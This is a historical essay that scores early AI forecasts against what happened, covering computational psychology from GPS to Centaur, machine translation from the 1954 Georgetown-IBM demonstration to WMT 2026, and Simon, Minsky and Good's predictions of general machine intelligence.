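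In 1958 Newell and colleagues said that a theory of problem solving should predict how a person performs on a given task and explain which processes the person uses. They needed a new kind of data to check the processes, so from early 1957 they had people think aloud while solving problems. Simon recalls that they first had to show how this differed from introspection, a method that psychologists had discredited decades earlier.

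Simon held this view for the rest of his life. When Gigerenzer and Goldstein called the mind-as-computer idea a metaphor, he objected that programs that simulate thought are as much theories as the differential equations of physics.

Bellman's 1958 letter, *On "Heuristic Problem Solving," by Simon and Newell*, opens with a mock "Principle of Optimism" for would-be prophets, which was never to make negative predictions. His serious complaint was that words such as "think" were undefined, and it bears more on this prediction than on the other three. It hardly matters for chess, where a win counts however the machine finds its moves. But a program is a theory of thinking only if it works the way a person does. Deep Blue beat Kasparov, yet we learn almost nothing from it about how he chose his moves. Simon and Newell replied that they meant the words exactly as people use them of humans, which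 committed them to showing, for each program, that its steps matched a person's.

### From the General Problem Solver to Centaur

The General Problem Solver was the first of these theories meant to cover many kinds of task. It often set goals within goals until it was no longer working on the original problem. In the 1960s Newell turned to production systems, collections of rules of the form "if this is the situation, do that". Any rule can apply when its condition holds, so the program is less likely to get stuck on one approach. Newell and Simon used such systems in their 1972 book *Human Problem Solving*. With Edward Feigenbaum and others, Simon also built EPAM, a model of memorising that sorts each item through a series of tests. IEEE Computer Society's *Herbert A. Simon* credits EPAM with simulating behaviour across a wide range of learning experiments.

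Two later systems were meant to cover all of cognition. Newell spent his last decade on Soar, which Laird and Rosenbloom (1992) describe in *The Research of Allen Newell*. When Soar's rules don't settle what to do next, it treats the impasse as a new problem and saves the solution as a new rule. ACT-R, by John Anderson of Carnegie Mellon, adds equations for how memories fade, and psychologists can test their predictions by timing recall. In the simplest case, with the usual settings, recall time grows with the square root of the time since a fact was last used, so a fact last used four times as long ago takes twice as long to recall.

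In July 2025 Marcel Binz, Eric Schulz and colleagues described a model called Centaur in *Nature*. They built it by further training Llama, a language model from Meta, on more than ten million choices that some 60,000 people had made in 160 psychology experiments. In nearly every experiment, Centaur outperformed existing psychological models at predicting the choices of people left out of its training data.

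The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues answered that predicting behaviour is not the same as explaining it. In their tests Centaur could recall as many as 256 digits, where people manage about seven. A model with that kind of memory presumably reaches its answers differently from people, even when the answers match. By the standard that Newell and colleagues set in 1958, Centaur predicts behaviour well but does badly at matching the process behind it, so even Simon would have been stretching to call this program a theory.

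### Are most theories programs?

In 1967, most psychological theories clearly weren't written as programs. Harvard's Center for Cognitive Studies was about as sympathetic to the new ideas as any place outside Pittsburgh, yet Gigerenzer and Goldstein found that it was still running no simulations of thought in 1969. Its computer was in use for 83 hours in an average week in 1965–66, including 56 hours of debugging and maintenance. At Simon's own university, most of the younger psychologists he tried to recruit from 1961 on stuck to behaviourism.

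Newell himself gave some of the best evidence against the prediction. In 1973, six years after the deadline, he complained that psychologists still mostly explained things by choosing between opposites, such as nature and nurture, and that matters were becoming less clear. Simon disagreed, the only time in 35 years that the two differed in print.

On the lenient reading, the prediction came true once leading theories described the mind as processing information the way a program does. Gigerenzer and Goldstein argue that psychologists accepted this view after personal computers reached their laboratories in the late 1970s. Any date between 1978 and 1985 seems defensible, which makes the prediction 10 to 17 years late, with a ratio of actual to predicted time between 2.0 and 2.7. That is the best result of the four, though the prediction fits the study of memory and reasoning much better than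 it fits clinical or social psychology.

Under the strict reading, more than half of all theories must be programs or explicit descriptions of how programs behave. Counting journal articles that contain a computational model would not show whether this is true, because hundreds of articles may test one model and many test no theory. Counting theories would be difficult because the phrase "qualitative statements" is ambiguous. "People can keep only a few things in mind at once" might count as a statement about a program with a small memory, or simply as an observation about people. Without an agreed count, the strict version remains unresolved and at least 59 years late. Theories in social, clinical and personality psychology are still mostly verbal, so a careful count would probably find that well under half of all theories qualify.

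## Fully automatic translation

When the forecast about translation came true depends heavily on the kind of translation. In January 1954 Léon Dostert expected results within five years. By 1964 computers could give readers the rough gist of a Russian scientific paper, and from 1977 they translated Canadian weather bulletins. Good general translation between major languages arrived between 2018 and 2024. No one has yet shown that any system matches professional translators on every kind of text in every language.

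### The demonstration of January 1954

Dostert had interpreted for General Eisenhower during the war and then organised the simultaneous interpretation at the Nuremberg trials. He went to the first conference on machine translation, in 1952, as a sceptic and left convinced that the field needed an experiment more than theory. IBM agreed to help. On 7 January 1954, at the company's New York headquarters, an operator who knew no Russian punched Russian sentences onto cards, and an IBM 701 computer printed an English version of each within seconds.

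The dictionary had only 250 entries, many of them stems or endings, according to the historian John Hutchins in *The first public demonstration of machine translation*. Each entry offered at most two English equivalents. Paul Garvin, a linguist at Georgetown, attached number codes to the entries and wrote six rules that used them. One code specified which rule to apply to an entry, and the rules for neighbouring entries used the other codes as clues. Depending on the clue, a rule picked the first or second equivalent. It could also swap two neighbouring items.

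The table follows a sentence that nearly all the newspapers quoted: "Vyelyichyina ugla opryedyelyayetsya otnoshyenyiyem dlyini dugi k radyiusu."

| Russian | Stored English | What the rule finds | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| vyelyichyina | magnitude | No choice to make | magnitude |
| ugl- | coal, or angle | The ending after it has code 222, so take the second | angle |
| -a | of, or nothing | The stem before it lacks code 23, so take the first and put it in front | of angle |
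| opryedyelyayetsya | is determined | No choice to make | is determined |
| otnoshyenyi- | relation, or the relation | A later ending has code 25, so take the second | the relation |
| -yem | by, or nothing | No code 23 before it, so put "by" in front | by the relation |
| dlyin- and -i | length; of | No code 23, so put "of" in front | of length |
| dug- and -i | arc; of | No code 23, so put "of" in front | of arc |
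| k | to, or for | The stem after it has code 221, so take the first | to |
| radyius- and -u | radius; to, or nothing | The word *k* has code 23, so the ending adds nothing | radius |

The printer typed "Magnitude of angle is determined by the relation of length of arc to radius", which is stiff but correct.

The stem *ugl-*, which the Russian words for "angle" and "coal" share, shows the method at its best. The program used their endings to tell them apart. The method's weakness was that each case ending had at most one English preposition. Translating *-yem* as "by" works for "determined by the relation", but Russian uses the same case to say that somebody works as a teacher, which these rules would have translated as "works by teacher".

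The linguists chose sentences that avoided such trouble. None was a question or contained a negative, and nearly all the verbs were in the third person. *The Georgetown-IBM experiment demonstrated in January 1954* (Hutchins, 2004) concludes that the program did translate its chemistry sentences and could have handled others built the same way. For the sentences on general topics, which reporters liked best, the linguists had written dictionary entries specifically to fit. Georgetown received funding for a full-scale project in 1956, and the new team studied the 1954 coding for a few months, then abandoned it.

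### "Five, perhaps three years"

A week after the demonstration, the Jamestown Post-Journal's *Electronic Brain Translates From Russian to English* (1954) quoted Dostert's forecast that "five, perhaps three years hence" electronic translation "in important functional areas of several languages may well be an accomplished fact". *Electronic Translation* (1954), in an engineering journal, has the same words, but this is weak confirmation because both articles closely follow IBM's press release.

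Dostert warned that nobody could yet put a Russian book in at one end of the machine and get an English one out at the other. He expected to start with a separate dictionary for each technical field and move on to everyday language only after gaining experience with these. A year later he wrote that the output should be clear and complete but might need some stylistic revision, as human translations do.

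Dostert had spoken only of important fields in several languages, and had said "may well", but the retellings leave out most of these qualifications. A reporter for the *Christian Science Monitor* wrote that within a few years machines would translate "all languages with equal aplomb and dispatch". Even Hutchins, who prints Dostert's exact words, sums up the mood as optimism that machines would translate "almost everything" within five years. The usual version now is that researchers said in 1954 that they would solve translation by 1959.

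His actual forecast was still much too early. At the demonstration he guessed that 100 rules would be enough for 20,000 words. Three years later, Dostert (1957) reported in *Brief History Of Machine Translation Research* that his project's analysis of Russian noun and verb endings alone took some 500 programming statements. A statement is not quite the same as a rule, but the guess was clearly far too low. The project's rules for deciding when an English noun needs "the" were right about 80% of the time. With less than two years left in his forecast, he described the researchers as "barely past the threshold" of their investigation.

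### Bar-Hillel and the box in the pen

In 1952 Yehoshua Bar-Hillel was probably the only person who spent more than half his working time on machine translation. He estimated that by the end of 1958 the field employed the equivalent of 200 to 250 full-time workers and cost about $3 million a year. He visited most of the American groups that autumn and concluded that many were pursuing the wrong goal.

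The goal was fully automatic high-quality translation, which means translating unrestricted text well without human help. Bar-Hillel set the standard at an average qualified translator, who also makes mistakes. In *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages* (Bar-Hillel, 1960), he wrote that he had an almost complete proof that machines could not reach this goal, "not only in the near future but altogether".

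The proof is in an appendix, *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation* (Bar-Hillel, 1960). A boy called Little John is looking for his toy box and finally finds it. "The box was in the pen." Suppose that "pen" can mean only a writing tool or an enclosure where small children play. The argument then goes roughly as follows:

1. To translate the sentence, one has to know which kind of pen it is, because most languages have different words for the two.
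2. The neighbouring words don't settle the matter. A program that links "pen" with "inkstand" will get "The pen was in the inkstand" right and "The inkstand was in the pen" wrong.
3. Readers settle it because they know how big toy boxes, playpens and writing pens are.
4. A computer doesn't know this. Giving it such knowledge in general would take a "universal encyclopedia", an idea he called "utterly chimerical".
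5. As long as such sentences turn up occasionally, a person has to check the whole output.

Step 3 was right and important. Warren Weaver, whose 1949 memorandum had started much of the research, had suggested that a program could work out any word's meaning by looking at enough words on either side. Bar-Hillel answered that this works for an intelligent reader, who uses knowledge that isn't in the text.

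The argument failed at step 4. To show that no encyclopedia could be big enough, Bar-Hillel pointed out that anyone who knows there are eight chairs in a room also knows there are more than five, fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on forever. People infer these facts when they need them instead of storing them all. He granted that a machine might do the same, but said nobody had seriously proposed how. That was true in 1960, but it doesn't prove his claim that no "imaginable" program could do it.

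He also assumed that people would have to put the knowledge in. Large language models acquire it by learning to predict words in enormous amounts of text. When current models translate Little John's story into French, they render "pen" as *parc* (playpen), not *stylo* (writing pen). The story is now a poor test, because textbooks have discussed it for decades and those discussions are in the models' training data. New sentences of the same type are fairer. To translate "The crane would not fit through the barn door" into German, a translator must choose between *Kran* (the machine) and *Kranich* (the bird), and only a sense of their sizes makes the machine more likely. Current models usually get such sentences right too.

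Masterman (1959), who led a research group in Cambridge, objected instead that Bar-Hillel's standard was too high. She defended a more modest aim, fully automatic translation that was "reasonably idiomatic".

Bar-Hillel was more successful at explaining why progress would slow down. A twenty-word Russian sentence might begin with tens of thousands of possible combinations of English words. If a program settles sixteen of the words and leaves three options for each of the other four, only 3^4 = 81 combinations remain, but those four words are the hard ones. He expected the last 20% of the work to take many times the effort of the first 80%, and a few per cent to remain impossible. In the meantime, he recommended having a machine draft the translation and a person correct it.

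### What the ALPAC report found

In October 1963 the American agencies that paid for the research asked for an independent review. John Pierce of Bell Telephone Laboratories chaired the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC). The committee first met in April 1964 and studied how well the government's need for translations, mostly from Russian, was being met. It published its results in *Language and Machines* (1966).

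The psychologist John Carroll, a member of the committee, ran its main experiment. He took three human and three machine translations of the Russian book *Machine and Thought* and picked 144 sentences at random. Eighteen Harvard students who knew no Russian rated how intelligible each sentence was, from 1 (hopeless) to 9 (reads like ordinary text). No student saw two versions of the same sentence. The human translations averaged 8.30, 8.21 and 7.36, and the machine translations 5.72, 5.50 and 4.73. A 5 meant that a reader could work out the general idea, but only after considerable study. The best machine-translated sentences scored higher than the worst human-translated ones.

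A separate study tested how well people understood machine translations. The table shows how much worse they did than readers of a human translation.

| Text | Accuracy | Reading speed | Comprehension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics, raw machine output | −10% | −21% | −29% |
| Physics, corrected by an editor | −3% | −11% | −13% |
| Earth sciences, raw machine output | −16% | −21% | −25% |
| Earth sciences, corrected by an editor | −5% | −11% | −23% |

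The raw output could be strange. One system left many Russian words untranslated and translated the Russian for guinea pigs literally, as "maritime piglets". Another printed several options for the reader to choose from, such as "onion/bow".

Machine translation didn't save much money either. The Air Force's system, with editors correcting the output, cost about $36 per thousand Russian words. The Air Force's own translators cost $40 and its outside contractors $33. A government service that used freelancers charged $16 per thousand English words and did better work. English usually needs more words than Russian, so that price isn't quite comparable with the others, but the difference in word count is too small to explain the gap. The Air Force system also took 109 days on average to deliver a document, while the freelance service promised 50 pages in 15 days.

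ALPAC found no shortage of human translators. The freelance service had 4,000 under contract and used about 300 in a typical month. The committee concluded there was "no immediate or predictable prospect of useful machine translation". It advised the government to support the computer study of language as a science, and to fund practical improvements such as faster publication and better glossaries for human translators. Its chairman separately proposed $2.5 to $3 million a year for the scientific research.

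The government mostly followed the negative half of this advice. Hutchins (1996), in *ALPAC*, writes that the report ended substantial American funding for about twenty years and convinced the public that machine translation had failed. He adds that funding ended less suddenly than people remember. Georgetown had received no funding since 1963, while projects at Wayne State University and the University of Texas continued into the 1970s.

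Hutchins also thinks the committee was unfair in places. It complained that the machine translations of 1964 read worse than those of 1954, although the 1954 program only had to translate sentences its makers had picked. The figure of $20 million spent on the field in ten years included computer equipment and unrelated work, and he thinks the true sum was nearer $12 or $13 million. But he agrees that the translations were poor. On the evidence it had, ALPAC was right about the translations of its day, and nobody produced good general translation for another half century.

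### How later methods got further

#### Hand-written rules

After 1954, programmers wrote much larger sets of rules that worked on whole sentences. A typical system identified the subject, verb and object, replaced the words and structures with those of the other language, and put the new sentence in order. It could therefore connect words that were far apart, which Garvin's rules could not.

A grammar broad enough to cover ordinary text allows too many analyses of a sentence. ALPAC counted this among the field's real discoveries, because linguists had believed that most everyday sentences had only one possible structure until computers produced others. Any rule added to exclude a wrong analysis of one sentence could also block the right analysis of another.

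#### Weather bulletins

One way to avoid Bar-Hillel's problem was to translate only one kind of text. From 1977, METEO, a system built by researchers at the University of Montreal, translated Canada's public weather forecasts from English into French. The forecasts used a small vocabulary and a few clipped sentence patterns, such as "Mainly cloudy with a few showers". In a forecast, "front" always means a boundary between air masses, not the front of a house, so this kind of ambiguity rarely arose. The program passed sentences it could not analyse to a human translator.

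Bar-Hillel had warned that a dictionary made for one subject is usually right, so nobody notices the rare case where a word has a different meaning. Weather forecasts had very few such cases. Most subjects have more, and attempts to repeat METEO's success with other kinds of text went much less well.

#### Statistics from parallel texts

In the late 1980s researchers at IBM stopped writing rules and had a computer learn from the proceedings of the Canadian parliament, which exist in both English and French. To translate a French sentence *f*, their system looked for the English sentence *e* with the highest value of

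P(e) × P(f | e)

The first factor is the probability that somebody would write *e* in English, which favours fluent sentences. The second is the probability that *f* would be the French translation of *e*, which favours sentences faithful to the original.

The computer estimated the second factor without a dictionary. Suppose it has only two pairs of phrases, "blue house" with *maison bleue* and "blue box" with *boîte bleue*. At first it treats every pairing of words within each pair of phrases as equally likely. "Blue" occurs with *bleue* twice and with *maison* and *boîte* once each, so its probability of meaning *bleue* is 1/2, and 1/4 for each of the others. The computer then counts again, using these probabilities as weights. Since "blue" is now less likely than "house" to mean *maison*, the computer matches *maison* more strongly with "house". After this second pass, the probability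 that "blue" means *bleue* is 3/5, and the probability that "house" means *maison* has risen from 1/2 to 4/7. Further passes raise both probabilities.

With millions of sentences, this method worked better than rules for many kinds of text, and a new language pair needed parallel texts but no new grammar. It also let the machine choose words by their frequency, which Bar-Hillel had specifically advised against. Such a system looked at only a few words at a time and would probably have put Little John's toy box inside a *stylo*, because writing pens are mentioned more often than playpens.

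#### Neural networks

Neural systems, which Google adopted for its public service in 2016, represent each word as a long list of numbers. In the design that became standard a year later, the network compares each word with all the others in the sentence and adjusts that word's numbers according to which other words seem relevant. "Pen" therefore gets different numbers in a sentence with "sheep" than in one with "ink". During training, the network receives a sentence and the beginning of its human translation, predicts the next word, and changes its settings slightly to make the right word more likely.

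This let the whole sentence affect every choice and made the output far more fluent. It also brought a danger that Bar-Hillel had worried about in 1960, translations of "low quality in a misleading and soothing disguise". A reader can see that something is wrong with "maritime piglets", but may not notice when a smooth sentence leaves out a "not".

#### Large language models

Most neural translation systems learned only from translated texts and worked on one sentence at a time. Large language models learn mainly from ordinary writing, which is vastly more plentiful and gives them the knowledge about boxes and pens that Bar-Hillel thought no machine could have. They can also read a whole document before translating it, which lets them keep a character's pronouns consistent from page to page. And they can follow instructions about tone or vocabulary, as a human translator would. They are weakest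 in languages with little written text.

### Have machines matched professional translators?

In March 2018 Microsoft announced that its system had reached human parity in translating news from Chinese into English. Bilingual evaluators had rated its translations of individual sentences from a standard test about as highly as those by professional translators.

Within months, other researchers found two problems with Microsoft's claim of parity. Samuel Läubli, Rico Sennrich and Martin Volk showed whole articles to professional translators, who preferred the human versions. Many machine errors, such as spelling a name two ways, can't be seen in a single sentence. Antonio Toral and colleagues noticed that about half the Chinese sentences in the test had been translated from English, which made them simpler and easier to translate back. On text originally written in Chinese, the human translators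 were still ahead. Microsoft's result was impressive, but it fell short of showing general parity with human translators.

The best regular evidence comes from the annual competition held by the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), in which human judges mark the errors in each translation and score it out of 100. *Estimating Machine Translation Difficulty* (2025) reports that the best system for each language in 2024 almost always scored between 90 and 100, and that the top systems made hardly any errors from English into Spanish. It concludes that the test had become too easy. The organisers, Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, were also cautious, and included "MT is Not Solved Yet" in the subtitle of *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (2024).

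The 2025 competition covered 30 language pairs and 60 systems, according to *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025). To make the test harder than the previous one, the organisers picked difficult texts and used whole documents of several paragraphs. Professionals judged half of the language pairs. Scores from 2025 can't be compared directly with those from 2024, since a lower score might only mean a harder text.

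The 2026 competition offered up to 20 language pairs, some into languages that are hard for machines to translate into. *WMT26 General MT shared task* (Kocmi, 2026) lists English into Kazakh, Ligurian, Ladin and Northern Sámi among the new pairs. Ladin and Northern Sámi have only tens of thousands of speakers each. *North Small Translate* (2026), a paper on a translation model from the company Cohere, describes an expanded version of the 2024 test as mostly "solved" by the top systems and the 2026 test as significantly harder.

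The 2026 competition also included human translations, and *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) ranked them against machine translations. Translations that people wrote from scratch ranked between 8th and 20th in the seven language pairs that included them, averaging 13.3. Translations that people made by correcting a draft ranked first or second in all six language pairs that included them, averaging 1.3.

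If these ranks are right, the best systems already beat an ordinary human translation in several languages, which is about the standard Bar-Hillel set. But a program produced the ranking, and its scores may simply reflect how polished the text is. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) warns that automatic rankings can favour systems that generate many drafts and use a similar scoring program to choose one. The human translators did best when they worked from a draft, which is close to the partnership Bar-Hillel recommended 66 years earlier.

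Specialist writing is still hard to translate automatically, even in widely spoken languages. In a 2026 competition on translating scientific texts from English into Turkish, which has more than 80 million speakers, a small model trained for the job beat GPT-5.2 at correcting drafts with a glossary. But FAU's *Overview of the SIGTURK 2026 Shared Task* (2026) reports that the models were well behind human experts at using the experts' terms. The world has about 7,000 languages, and translation competitions test a few dozen. Nobody has shown that machines equal professionals in the rest, many of which have hardly any written text.

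### Four dates for one forecast

Dostert spoke in January 1954 and allowed at most five years, so his forecast was due in January 1959.

| Test | Date passed | Delay (years) | Delay ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rough gist of technical text | 1964 | 5 | 2.0 |
| Reliable translation in one narrow domain | 1977 | 18 | 4.6 |
| Good general translation between major languages | 2018–2024 | 59–65 | 12.8–14.0 |
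| Parity with professionals on any text in any language | Unresolved | At least 67 | At least 14.4 |

The date for rough gist is when the Air Force's system became fully operational. Two nuclear research centres were using the Georgetown system by about the same time, and Hutchins (2014) notes that many of its readers were satisfied because they wanted information quickly and could tolerate bad English. The third test has a range of dates because people can reasonably disagree about what counts as good. The earliest defensible date is 2018, when judges looking at one sentence at a time could no longer separate the best system's translations from those of professionals. By 2024, human judges could find few errors in the best systems' translations of ordinary text.

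Dostert's own forecast belongs between the first and third rows. He specified several languages and important fields of knowledge, so getting the gist of Russian alone wouldn't fulfil it, and neither would a system that translates weather forecasts. But he didn't promise translations of everyday language or novels. Hutchins, in *Machine Translation*, places the first operational systems of the field's revival in the 1980s, when large organisations began using them for technical documents in several languages, usually with a person correcting the result. If those systems count, Dostert was 21 to 30 years late, with a ratio between 5.2 and 7.0. If the translations must need no correction except for style, his forecast wasn't fulfilled until neural translation, nearly sixty years after the due date.

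The last two rows mainly measure the popular version of Dostert's forecast, in which machines would translate everything by 1959. Their ratios are much higher than the ratio of about 4 for chess, partly because Dostert allowed so little time. If he had said ten years, good general translation would have been only slightly less late, at 54 to 60 years, but the ratio would have halved to between 6.4 and 7.0.

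## General problem solving and machines that do any human work

A program can master chess, theorem proving, music or translation and be useless at the other three. Simon, Minsky and Good also forecast machines that would match or outdo people at nearly everything. None of these forecasts had completely come true by December 2026, though some were much closer than others.

The first program with this aim was the General Problem Solver, or GPS. Laird and Rosenbloom date its first flowchart to October 1957. GPS was probably still a design on paper a month later, when Simon told his audience in Pittsburgh that machines would handle every kind of human problem in a "visible future".

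### How GPS solved a problem

Newell, Shaw and Simon presented the General Problem Solver (GPS) in Paris in June 1959, and the magazine Computers and Automation (1959) printed their paper the next month. GPS worked on problems that a person had described in terms of objects and operators. An object is a state of affairs, such as a position in a game or a line in a proof. An operator turns one object into another, as a saw turns logs into boards.

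GPS chose its operators by means-ends analysis, which the paper illustrates with a father who wants to take his son to nursery school. At each step, he looks for the difference between what he has and what he wants, and then for something that reduces it. His son is some distance from the school, and a car reduces distance. The car won't start because it needs a new battery. A repair shop has batteries, but nobody there knows that he needs one, so he can tell them by telephone.

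The program did this with three kinds of goal:

1. *Transform one object into another.* GPS compares the two, picks the most important difference and sets itself the goal of reducing it.
2. *Reduce a difference.* GPS looks in a table for an operator that affects differences of this kind and sets itself the goal of applying it.
3. *Apply an operator.* If the object meets the operator's conditions, GPS goes ahead. If not, it sets itself the goal of transforming the object into one that does.

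The third kind of goal can lead back to the first, so GPS may repeat this loop several times before it changes anything. It also checks each new goal and drops any that looks no easier than the goal it is meant to help achieve.

The Tower of Hanoi puzzle illustrates the method. A small, a medium and a large disc sit in a pile on peg A, with the largest at the bottom. The player must move the pile to peg C, using peg B as a spare. Only the top disc of a pile can move, and no disc may rest on a smaller one. Suppose a programmer has told GPS that the large disc's position matters most and the small disc's matters least.

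1. The large disc is on A and should be on C. Moving it there would remove the difference, but first the other two discs have to be on B.
2. GPS takes the medium disc first. To move it to B, the small disc has to be out of the way on C.
3. Nothing is blocking the small disc, so GPS moves it to C. It then moves the medium disc to B and the small disc on top of it.
4. The large disc is now free, and GPS moves it to C.
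5. The most important remaining difference is that the medium disc is on B. GPS moves the small disc to A, the medium disc to C and the small disc to C.

This takes seven moves, the fewest possible, with no wrong turns. But the result depends on how the programmer ranked the differences. If the programmer had ranked the small disc first, GPS would have moved it straight to C, where neither larger disc could be placed on top of it. Moving it away would have brought back the difference ranked as most important, so the program would have been stuck. Much of the solution therefore came from the programmer, who already understood the puzzle.

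### Why more tasks did not make it general

GPS began with symbolic logic. It had twelve operators, each a rule for rewriting formulas, and a table that linked them to six kinds of difference. In the example that Computers and Automation printed, it started with "R, and if not P then Q" and had to reach "Q or P, and R". The solution has three steps, but GPS went through 16 goals to find it. The paper also applied the program to trigonometric identities.

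By the end of the 1960s the list was much longer. Ernst and Newell (1969), in *GPS*, tried the program on eleven tasks. Several were classic puzzles: the Tower of Hanoi, measuring water with two jugs, a monkey trying to reach bananas, turning over three coins, and two river crossings, one with missionaries and cannibals and one with a father and his sons. The others were integration, proving theorems in a richer logic, parsing sentences, continuing a series of letters, and the bridges of Königsberg, which asks for a walk that crosses each of seven bridges exactly once. Euler proved in the eighteenth century that no such walk exists, but GPS could not prove this and could only search for a route without finding one.

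Newell, Shaw and Simon called GPS general because they had separated its methods from its knowledge of any one subject, so the same methods could work on different subjects. This was an advance on the Logic Theorist, whose rules of thumb applied only to logic. But for every new task somebody had to supply the objects, the operators, the differences, the table linking them and the ranking. Simon recalls that the research found ways for GPS to learn which operators reduced which differences. The programmer still had to decide what to include in the description of the problem, and Laird and Rosenbloom count this among the program's weaknesses.

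They show how much this decision matters with the puzzle DONALD + GERALD = ROBERT, in which each letter stands for a different digit and D is 5. The right-hand column is 5 + 5, so T is 0, with 1 to carry. The next column is L + L + 1, which is always odd, so R is odd. In the left-hand column, 5 + G, plus any carry, equals R, so R is greater than 5 and must be 7 or 9. A solver that tracks carries and odd and even numbers gets this far in a few seconds, while one that can only substitute digits for letters and check the sum has to try many more possibilities. GPS could work with whichever description it was given, but it could not come up with the better one.

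A person would therefore have had to write a new description for a twelfth task. The number of tasks mostly measured how many problems people had prepared for the program. The title of Ernst and Newell's conference paper, *Some issues of representation in a general problem solver* (1967), suggests that they too saw the description of tasks as a central issue.

Describing a problem in GPS's terms was also easy to mistake for making progress on it. The 1959 paper points out that chess fits the scheme, with positions as objects, legal moves as operators and checkmate as the goal. Writing a computer program fits it too. But the paper acknowledges that no chess or checkers program had made essential use of GPS's main principle, breaking a goal into easier ones.

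Newell and Simon found another gap between GPS and people. Their subjects would sketch a solution to a logic problem while ignoring the details, then go back and fill them in. Newell and Simon added a planning method of this kind to GPS, but according to Laird and Rosenbloom, no version of the program switched between the sketch and the details as easily as people did.

### Simon on any work a man can do

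The "visible future" forecast has no date, and it is unclear what would fulfil it. Muehlhauser thinks that, next to Simon's ten-year predictions, it sounds as if Simon expected highly general machines within a few decades. Simon spoke of the range of problems that machines could "handle", which need not mean handling them as well as people do. Large language models will attempt almost any problem that can be put into words, so the forecast has come true on a lenient reading, but it is only partly fulfilled if machines must be competent across the whole range.

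In 1960 Simon made his best-known broad forecast, that machines would be capable, within twenty years, "of doing any work that a man can do". The line comes from his essay on whether machines would manage the corporation of 1985. Langlois (2002), in *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work*, calls the essay marvellous but somewhat neglected. People who quote the forecast usually leave out that Simon went on to describe the jobs people would keep, using the economic principle of comparative advantage.

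Suppose a machine can process 40 invoices or repair two boilers in an hour, and a person can process five invoices or repair one boiler. The machine is better at both, but each boiler repaired means 20 fewer invoices processed if the machine does the repair and only five fewer if the person does. A firm with one of each should put the machine on the invoices and the person on the boilers.

By this reasoning, Simon expected people in 1980 to keep their greatest advantage in work that required flexibility in rough surroundings. His examples included some manual jobs, operating machines such as earth-movers, some unstructured problem solving, and face-to-face services. He thought people would do somewhat less of an organisation's daily work and somewhat more maintenance of the system that did it.

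Muehlhauser takes this as a reason to doubt that Simon was talking about human-level AI. It seems a weak reason, because comparative advantage gives people something to do even if machines are better at everything, as with the boilers. Simon also kept the two ideas apart by beginning one sentence with "Technologically" and the next with "Economically". The first sentence, about what machines can do, is the forecast to score. The context shows that he did not expect mass unemployment by 1980. It also makes the forecast harder to fulfil, because the passage discusses earth-movers and manual jobs, so "any work" has to include physical work.

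Langlois judged in 2002 that the essay's predictions had held up remarkably well, unlike Simon's more famous ones. That judgment is fair for the economic half of the predictions. Langlois also argued that it would continue to make economic sense to build "idiots-savants", machines that were each very good at a narrow job. This looked right for about twenty years, but a single large language model can translate a letter, write a program and prove a theorem.

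In a 1960 passage that Langlois quotes, Simon listed people's strengths as a brain that is a flexible, general-purpose problem solver, flexible use of the senses and hands, and legs that can carry all this over rough ground. AI has reduced people's advantage most in the first and much less in the other two.

### Minsky's generation

In 1961 Minsky, then 33, said that machines "may" surpass people in general intelligence "within our lifetime". If he meant his own lifetime, the forecast was due by 2016, when he died, and has so far taken at least 1.2 times as long as he allowed. But he said only that it might happen, so no outcome could have proved the forecast wrong.

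He was much firmer in 1967. He pointed to machines that played games and learned to play them, that worked on abstract mathematics and that dealt with ordinary language. He was convinced that within a generation "few compartments of intellect will remain outside the machine's realm", and that people would have substantially solved the problem of creating artificial intelligence.

A generation is usually 25 to 30 years, which makes the forecast due between 1992 and 1997. Computers of the mid-1990s were about to win at chess but could not hold a conversation, so on any reasonable reading the forecast missed its deadline. As of 2026, the claim about compartments of intellect is close to true, since it covers only most kinds of intellectual work and doesn't mention physical work. Whether anyone has "substantially solved" AI is more doubtful, so the forecast is best marked as partly fulfilled.

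### Good's three dates

Good's earliest forecast, made in 1959, was that "a really useful artificial brain" would exist by 1989 at the latest. The chatbots that millions of people were using by 2023 arguably meet that description. His later forecasts were far more demanding.

In 1962 Good argued from evolution that a human baby is the product of billions of years, of which its ancestors spent only about a million in human form. So he thought the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, even though a lizard can't play checkers. A machine equal to a baby would then cost many times as much, and one equal to the baby Newton only a few per cent more than that. People could educate this machine, teach it how it worked and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. Science would then develop explosively. Good guessed that all this would happen in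 1978, at a cost of 10^8.7 dollars, or about $500 million, give or take a factor of ten.

Good seems to have been right that matching a lizard was the hard part, but wrong that everything else had to come after it. Samuel's program was already playing checkers when Good wrote, and today's models prove theorems that had defeated mathematicians for decades, but engineers still can't build a robot that scrambles over rocks and catches insects as well as a lizard does.

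Part of Good's 1962 forecast has arguably come true. In October 2026, OpenAI released solutions to a large number of problems at once, which was explosive progress by any ordinary standard, at least in mathematics. Good expected such progress in every science, and he expected machines to take over the design of their successors. AI companies use their models to help build the next ones, but people still direct that work.

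In 1965 Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". He thought it "more probable than not" that somebody would build one in the twentieth century. In 1970 he gave the date as about 1994, plus or minus ten years. No machine meets this definition, because the best people are still ahead in some intellectual activities.

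In 1962 he thought the wait would be 16 years, and in 1970 he thought it would be another 24. His predicted date had moved from 1978 to 1994, or two years later for each year that passed.

### The quotation in *Life*

The most extreme forecast of the period is probably not genuine. In 1970 *Life* magazine published Brad Darrach's article "Meet Shaky, the first electronic person", about a robot at the Stanford Research Institute. Darrach quoted Minsky as saying that in three to eight years there would be "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being". The machine would read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics, tell a joke and have a fight. It would then educate itself, reach genius level within months and soon afterwards have incalculable powers. Darrach added that other researchers found this timetable a little wishful and commonly replied "give us 15 years".

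According to the histories that Muehlhauser consulted, Minsky vehemently denied the quotation as soon as he saw it in print, and he wrote a long rebuttal. In an interview published in 1997, he said Darrach had made it up. The early denial is much better evidence than the later one, because in 1970 the forecast still had eight years to run and Minsky had no failed prediction to disown.

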